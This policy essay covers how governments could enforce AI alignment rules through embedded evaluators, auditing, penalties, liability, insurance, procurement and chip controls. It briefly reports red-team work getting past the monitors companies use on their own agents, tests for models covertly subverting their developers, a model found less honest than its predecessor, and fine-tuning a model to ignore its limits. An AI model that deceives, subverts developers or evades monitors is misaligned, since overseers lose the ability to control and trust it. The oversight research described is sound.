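Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version still come too late to catch a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Someone who tests only the model can miss both these procedures and the software around the model. Irene Solaiman,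 Hugging Face's policy chief, has noted that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Deeper access has already let evaluators find faults that no customer could have found. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In separate exercises, evaluators spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, as METR reported in March and October.

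### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, use its equipment, and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced assessments by four organisations on narrower terms.

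| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Its findings, without a veto but with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
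| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results for released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six people from Apollo. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds about that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's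 board. The public would therefore learn least about internal models, the kind involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

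Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Apollo, for example, will look for attempts at subversion in training, tests and internal use, which is much more relevant to alignment than anything the EU has yet asked OpenAI.

### What the public learns

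METR's first big assessment from inside Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot, though little of it may reach a government. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October, putting in about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about fifteen times, reviewed internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

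METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. It could redact anything non-public from this report, whereas EconoTimes described the October terms as covering only predefined categories of sensitive information. The difference may be because the work began before Anthropic announced those terms. Under both arrangements, Anthropic decides which information qualifies for redaction.

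METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the private report, an outsider would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

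A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of December 4 to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator can't base a fine on evidence that it isn't allowed to see, even though the company may have good commercial reasons for the redactions and the details could help a careless rival. A law could solve this by requiring developers to give officials the full report in confidence and limiting only what officials publish.

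Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. METR has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't make those examiners leave.

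Even examiners with legal powers can fail to stop misconduct. In 2016, American authorities fined Wells Fargo because its employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers had not asked for. The federal regulator had examiners working at the bank while this happened. The regulator's own review found that these examiners knew by 2010 of about 700 employee complaints about sales practices and did not follow them up properly.

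### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have an annual audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

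The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In 233 of them, picked at random, the auditor was chosen by lottery and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants hired their own auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on the researchers' combined measure, even though the plants had no new emissions limits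 to meet.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the lottery or the central fund would achieve alone. Smoke audits are also easier to check than audits of AI models, because a technician can put a second probe in the same chimney. But a second evaluator can still repeat a sample of an AI audit's tests or reread a sample of its logs. If a regulator rechecks one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five audits has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵).

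METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for their assessments, which removes the most obvious pressure on them. But they still depend on developers for access, and may soften their criticism to keep it. Even an honest evaluator may also be influenced by the prospect that a company it examines might buy it. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

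These findings bear on proposals for a market of private verifiers, which the state would accredit and developers would hire. One such proposal, SB 813, which California considered in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits, making a lenient certifier even more attractive. Accreditation can exclude incompetent verifiers, but Gujarat's auditors were also accredited. It would be safer for the state to assign the verifier, pay it from a common fund that developers fill, and recheck some of its work. With so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might often send the same people back to the same company, but the company would no longer be choosing them.

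Verifiers also need definite claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

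### When a company certifies itself

American aviation law goes further than letting companies choose their auditors. It lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. This makes some sense because the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand the aircraft, and for decades the system worked well enough that flying became extremely safe. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

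Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing made it considerably more powerful during development. The FAA delegated much of the safety review to Boeing, and FAA officials did not fully understand how the system had changed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes. In a 2016 survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did safety reviews for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

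Boeing's experience is a warning for AI because an agency with a few dozen evaluators would have the same reason as the FAA to delegate safety checks to a company's own employees. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more say over which employees could do this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with it. An AI law could copy both measures for the staff who run a developer's alignment tests, and could also let them take disagreements straight to the regulator.

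### Whistleblowers

Employees who speak up can raise the chance of detection at little cost to the regulator. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed.

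A rule against retaliation helps whistleblowers, but it doesn't compensate them for what they may lose. An engineer at a leading AI company can hold shares worth millions of dollars, and the share price may fall if the accusation is true. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

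The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At that rate, a $1.5 billion fine would bring a reward of $150 million to $450 million, more than most employees' shares are worth. Rewards this large would also attract weak or malicious claims, so the regulator would need staff to sort through them. Employees also can't report a fault that nobody at the company has noticed.

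### Choosing a penalty

Fines are easy to scale, but shareholders pay them, and the manager who decided to break the rule may have left before the fine is imposed. A company can also treat a predictable fine as a business cost. If the fine for skipping a test is $1 million and the test would delay a $50 million launch, the company may choose to skip the test and pay the fine.

Taking a product off the market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If the developer in the example earned $30 billion of its $50 billion from one model, a shutdown would cost it about $82 million in revenue a day. A 19-day shutdown, as long as the American one in June 2026, would cost it more than the maximum European fine. Similarly, the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion. By comparison, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation, to settle a criminal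 charge of deceiving the FAA.

A penalty deters only if the company expects the regulator to use it. Officials will hesitate to turn off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and the developer knows this. Smaller penalties are more credible. A regulator could stop the company from signing up new customers, or require a person to approve the model's actions until the company fixes the fault.

Personal liability penalizes the people who make a company's decisions. Since 2002, the heads of listed American companies have had to certify their accounts, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for AI could require a named executive to certify that the company ran its tests, reported all the results and kept its logs. It would make little sense to require anyone to certify that a model is aligned, because no one could honestly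 do so.

Naming the executive in advance matters because blame is hard to assign afterwards. After the Boeing crashes, prosecutors charged only one person, a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. But the threat of prison can drive careful people away from the jobs where they would do the most good, and it gives managers a reason to avoid receiving bad news in writing. The offence should therefore include failing to set up the tests and reports that would have revealed the problem.

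### Letting victims sue

Civil liability makes a developer pay the people it harms. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which leads back to disputes about what good alignment testing involves. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was. This is an advantage for AI because the court only needs to establish that the model caused the damage, without deciding whether it was aligned. A developer would then have a reason to fix any fault it could find, including faults that no regulator had thought of.

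Penalties may be enough when a company's agent deletes a customer's records or breaks into another firm. They work badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount (Steven Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

Suppose a developer worth $300 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $3 trillion. The expected harm is $3 billion a year, so a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and removes the risk would save society an average of $2 billion a year. But if the catastrophe happens, the developer goes bankrupt and loses $300 billion, so its own expected loss is only $300 million a year. On average, it saves $700 million a year by going without the precaution. Higher damages wouldn't change this, because the developer can't pay more than it is worth.

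This is the strongest economic argument for rules that apply before any harm occurs. If the law fines the developer $1.5 billion for each year without the precaution, the developer can afford the fine and will comply if the chance of detection exceeds 700/1,500, or about 47%. Shavell's earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), also gives the main reason to keep lawsuits, which is that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, and liability makes them use that knowledge. A sensible law would therefore use liability for ordinary damage and rules set in advance for catastrophes.

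### Compulsory insurance

Governments often require insurance from people who might cause more damage than they can pay for, as most countries do with drivers. An insurer also has reasons to act like an inspector. It can refuse to cover a developer with poor safeguards, charge a careful one less, and send its own engineers to check those safeguards. American boiler insurers did this in the nineteenth century, when boilers regularly exploded.

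However, insurers need to estimate how often accidents happen, and frontier AI has a short and rapidly changing record. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. The insurance market also couldn't cover the catastrophe in the example, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital.

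Nuclear power is the nearest precedent. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and each must now also contribute if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount. Sharing the liability gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave, which would be useful among five or six AI developers. But the cap subsidizes the industry, because others bear the cost of any damage above it.

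In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes whose damages they could never afford. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such a near miss is 100 times as likely as the $3 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $30 billion to the damages for each one, which the developer could afford. With one near miss expected every ten years, the extra damages would average $3 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

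Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, though, and a court that guessed wrongly could bankrupt a careful company. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, so courts could not award such a sum for an incident with little direct damage without a new law.

Huge damages would also tempt developers to hide near misses, the incidents regulators most need to study. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a confidential NASA system, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. An AI law could likewise reduce penalties for incidents that developers promptly report, while still making them compensate victims.

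### Buying only from developers that comply

A government can also reward developers that comply by buying from them. It can set conditions in a contract much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and it doesn't have to prove a violation before declining to buy. In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags when few manufacturers offered them, years before the law required airbags in every new car.

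Suppose the developer in the first example could earn $200 million from government contracts, but only if it first showed that it had observed the required delay. Skipping the delay would lose it those contracts, so its gain from skipping would fall from $500 million to $300 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 33% to 20%. If the government instead took the developer's word and cancelled the contracts only after catching it, the required chance would be 29%. Purchasing rules therefore work better when suppliers must produce evidence before the sale.

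The United States has already used contracts to influence how models behave. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to make suppliers pay to replace a model that breaks those terms. A government could also write alignment conditions into its contracts, such as access for evaluators, complete logs and quick reporting of incidents. Hospitals, banks and other governments might copy these conditions, which would give developers more to gain by complying.

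The government is still a modest customer for the largest developers. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the full $200 million would be 0.4% of that revenue even if it all arrived in one year. A developer that doesn't want government contracts loses nothing by ignoring their conditions.

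## Can governments control who has the computing power?

Although a developer can do without government contracts, it needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. A government that controls the supply of these chips could refuse them to any developer that breaks its rules.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power, or compute, is easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Few companies make them, and a government can count them and withhold them. It can also detect large clusters of chips, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

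### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

The supply chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture nearly all the world's AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. TSMC then combines the chips with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies. Nvidia's designs account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview by the research group Epoch AI.

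Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A government can therefore also reach these developers through the companies that rent chips to them.

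| Link in the chain | Who dominates it | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | License each export |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | License exports |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Make the factory check whose chip it is producing |
| Design and sale | Nvidia | License sales, keep a register of chips |
| Data centres | Five American companies | Require reports on large clusters, inspect them |
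| Cloud customers | Frontier developers | Have providers identify them, report large training runs and cut off violators |

Only a few governments can use the controls in the upper half of this table. The United States can apply them even to goods made abroad, because its export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. A country without a chip industry can control only the data centres on its own territory.

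### How many chips a frontier model takes

Laws usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit, can deliver about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, therefore takes

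10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, they would cost nearly $1 billion. At roughly 1,000 watts each, they would use as much electricity as about 29,000 American homes, so they would be hard to hide.

Leading developers now have far more than this. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the same efficiency, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

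The European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about what 2,900 chips can do in 100 days. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The threshold is useful mainly because an inspector can check a developer's estimate against its chip count and electricity bill.

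### Why fixed thresholds age

Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the amount falls threefold a year, the developer that needed 29,000 chips will need about 3,200 two years later. The fall may be much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimated it at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold.

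| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed two years later, for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 7,200 |
| 3-fold | 3,200 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 290 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 12 |

At the low end of estimates of algorithmic progress, a violator would still need a data centre, while at the high end two servers would be enough. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate, based on how quickly later developers match an existing model with less compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours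 strict limits on AI development.

Small developers may not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a small group working in secret would save less compute than Ho's average suggests. However, these experiments were millions of times smaller than a frontier run. A small group can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute.

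The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year. A threshold that only the biggest run reaches today will be 1/25 the size of the biggest run in two years, so it will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger, but raise it to cover only the leading developers. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, but no single threshold can achieve both aims for long. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training.

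Experts also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would also regulate any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $540,000 at launch, which many universities could afford. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect people's privacy. A government could follow that advice today, but if Ho's best guess is right, within a few years it would have to choose between monitoring ordinary laboratories and abandoning the original limit.

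### Checking cloud customers

Because most frontier developers rent their chips, several proposals would give cloud providers duties like those of banks. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities, keep records, report large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules.

A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the provider bills it for 300,000 chip-days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP. The provider could report that the customer may be about to cross the European threshold, and an official could ask what the customer is training. If the customer refused to answer, the provider could cut off its access within minutes, but it could not retrieve weights the customer had already copied elsewhere.

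A customer could avoid a report by renting 1,000 chips from each of five providers, perhaps through five shell companies. No provider would see more than a fifth of the run. To detect this, a regulator would have to receive all five providers' records and learn who owned the shell companies. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents out chips and trains its own frontier models, so a rival might reasonably object to explaining its training plans to Google rather than to a public official.

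The rules in force require much less than this. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with hacking. It had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme like this, the United States can't know how Chinese companies use its chips or enforce its existing restrictions. Since November 2026, American export rules have required checks on who uses large amounts of compute in data centres abroad. The checks are meant to identify customers from certain countries, regardless of what those customers are training.

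### How well the chip controls have worked

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and in April 2025, then partly loosened them. When the government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told TIME that limited access to chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress. Chinese customs officials initially blocked H200 imports.

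Many chips reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate was 530,000 based on chips that went missing outside China and 700,000 based on grey-market sales inside it. The biggest uncertainty was how much smuggling went unnoticed. Even the low end of the range is ten times the 29,000 chips in the example above, although the smuggled chips are spread among many small buyers who could not easily combine them.

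Some of the smuggling was easy to see. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, where selling them is legal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

American prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. In one, they charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Most such allegations remain unproven, and prosecutors can't get the chips back from China even if they convict the smugglers.

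The controls on manufacturing equipment have worked better. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must use older production methods, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't compensate by making more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. EUV machines are also easier to track than chips. Each weighs about 165 tons, and the only company that makes them knows where it delivered each one. By late 2025, the largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, many of them to companies that could resell them.

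The controls have a drawback even when they work. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The United States does not control chips that China designs and makes itself, so it would have less leverage over Chinese developers if it later wanted to make safety a condition of supply.

An alignment rule should be easier to enforce than the controls on China, which are directed at a large state that wants the chips and tolerates the people who smuggle them. A single American or European developer that refused an inspection would have no such protection. It would struggle to buy 29,000 chips without Nvidia or a cloud provider noticing, though it would be much less likely to be caught buying 290.

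### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. This was possible because of the Commerce Department's 2009 advice on remote computing, which the department reaffirmed in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

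A scandal over Megaspeed increased the pressure to change this. The Singapore-based company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved what happened to the rest. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

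The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The department then announced the new rule. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. If Trump was right, Lutnick delayed for diplomatic reasons, and better evidence would not have led him to act sooner.

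The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia. It also covers subsidiaries of those companies, and chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Separately, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have their designs manufactured elsewhere.

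"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP and about a year to complete one of 10^25. The limit is strict today, but if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, then in two years 760 H100s could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP after 38 days of training.

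A customer can also try to get around the limit by using several data centres. The rule counts "linked" centres together if they share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but a supplier has to know about the link. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips to run their recommendation systems, so an inspector will have to check that they don't use the chips for anything else. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to say how well the rule works.

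The new rule also formally repealed the Biden-era controls on exporting model weights, although the American government has tightened its controls on the chips used to train models.

### Training spread over many sites

Most ways of monitoring compute rely on a large training run happening in one place. It normally does, because the chips have to exchange updates to the model's weights after every step. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, which take up 200 gigabytes, and each step lasts ten seconds. Two sites that swapped a full set of updates after every step would need a connection carrying 160 gigabits a second. If each site instead worked alone for 500 steps before swapping, they would need only 0.32 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business internet line can carry.

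Researchers at frontier companies and in smaller groups keep publishing better versions of this method. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on clusters that are each too small to monitor. A developer would need 39 sites to assemble 29,000 chips in groups of no more than 760. A government could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for traffic typical of such training. Barnett, who works at MIRI, warns that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters intrudes on more people.

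Spreading a training run across multiple sites hides it, but the developer still has to buy or rent all 29,000 chips and usually loses some efficiency. Records of who bought the chips would therefore be more useful than satellite photographs of large buildings. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold, and recommends that governments start now and keep the supply chain concentrated. Improvements in efficiency are harder to deal with because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

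### What training compute leaves out

A model can also become more capable without further training if it runs with more compute. It can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that they all count only the compute used for training, not for running the model (inference). A developer could keep a training run just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and then increase the compute used for each answer tenfold without crossing it.

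Running a model is harder to police than training one. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips may run on a few. But if the model becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time, or when thousands of copies work together, its user needs a large cluster, which a government that monitors such clusters could still find. Rules based on the number of chips rather than the number of training operations have the advantage that they can cover both uses. The November rule applies to a data centre where restricted customers use more than about 760 H100s' worth of chips, whether to train models or to run them.

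The amount of compute used to train a model also doesn't show whether it is aligned. Counting operations could not have revealed that OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor. Developers can change a finished model's behaviour with fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold. A developer could use that much to train the model to ignore its limits, and a cloud provider would see only a modest bill.

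A regulator could still use compute to decide which developers to inspect, and deny compute to those that refuse inspection. To require alignment this way, it would have to make access to chips depend on inspection results. American chip controls depend on where a customer is headquartered, so a California company can rent as many chips as it can afford, regardless of how its last model behaved.

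## Could the chips enforce the rules themselves?

American chip controls apply when somebody sells, ships or rents out a chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into the chip, or into the firmware that starts and runs it, that would report on or restrict the chip's use afterwards. A regulator could use such mechanisms to stop a developer that failed an inspection from using chips it already owned.

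### Proving what a chip is running

Remote attestation lets an inspector check a distant chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version that Nvidia's H100 already has. The factory fuses a secret cryptographic key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then calculate a hash of its software, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hash. A valid signature proves that the report came from a chip with a genuine key, and including the random number prevents anyone from reusing an earlier report.

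A developer could use attestation to show that it ran a certain test, or kept a training run below a threshold, without handing over the model's weights. However, the products the taxonomy reviewed could not yet attest to a job spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Chip companies also designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand an owner with a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an older Intel system for isolating software, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

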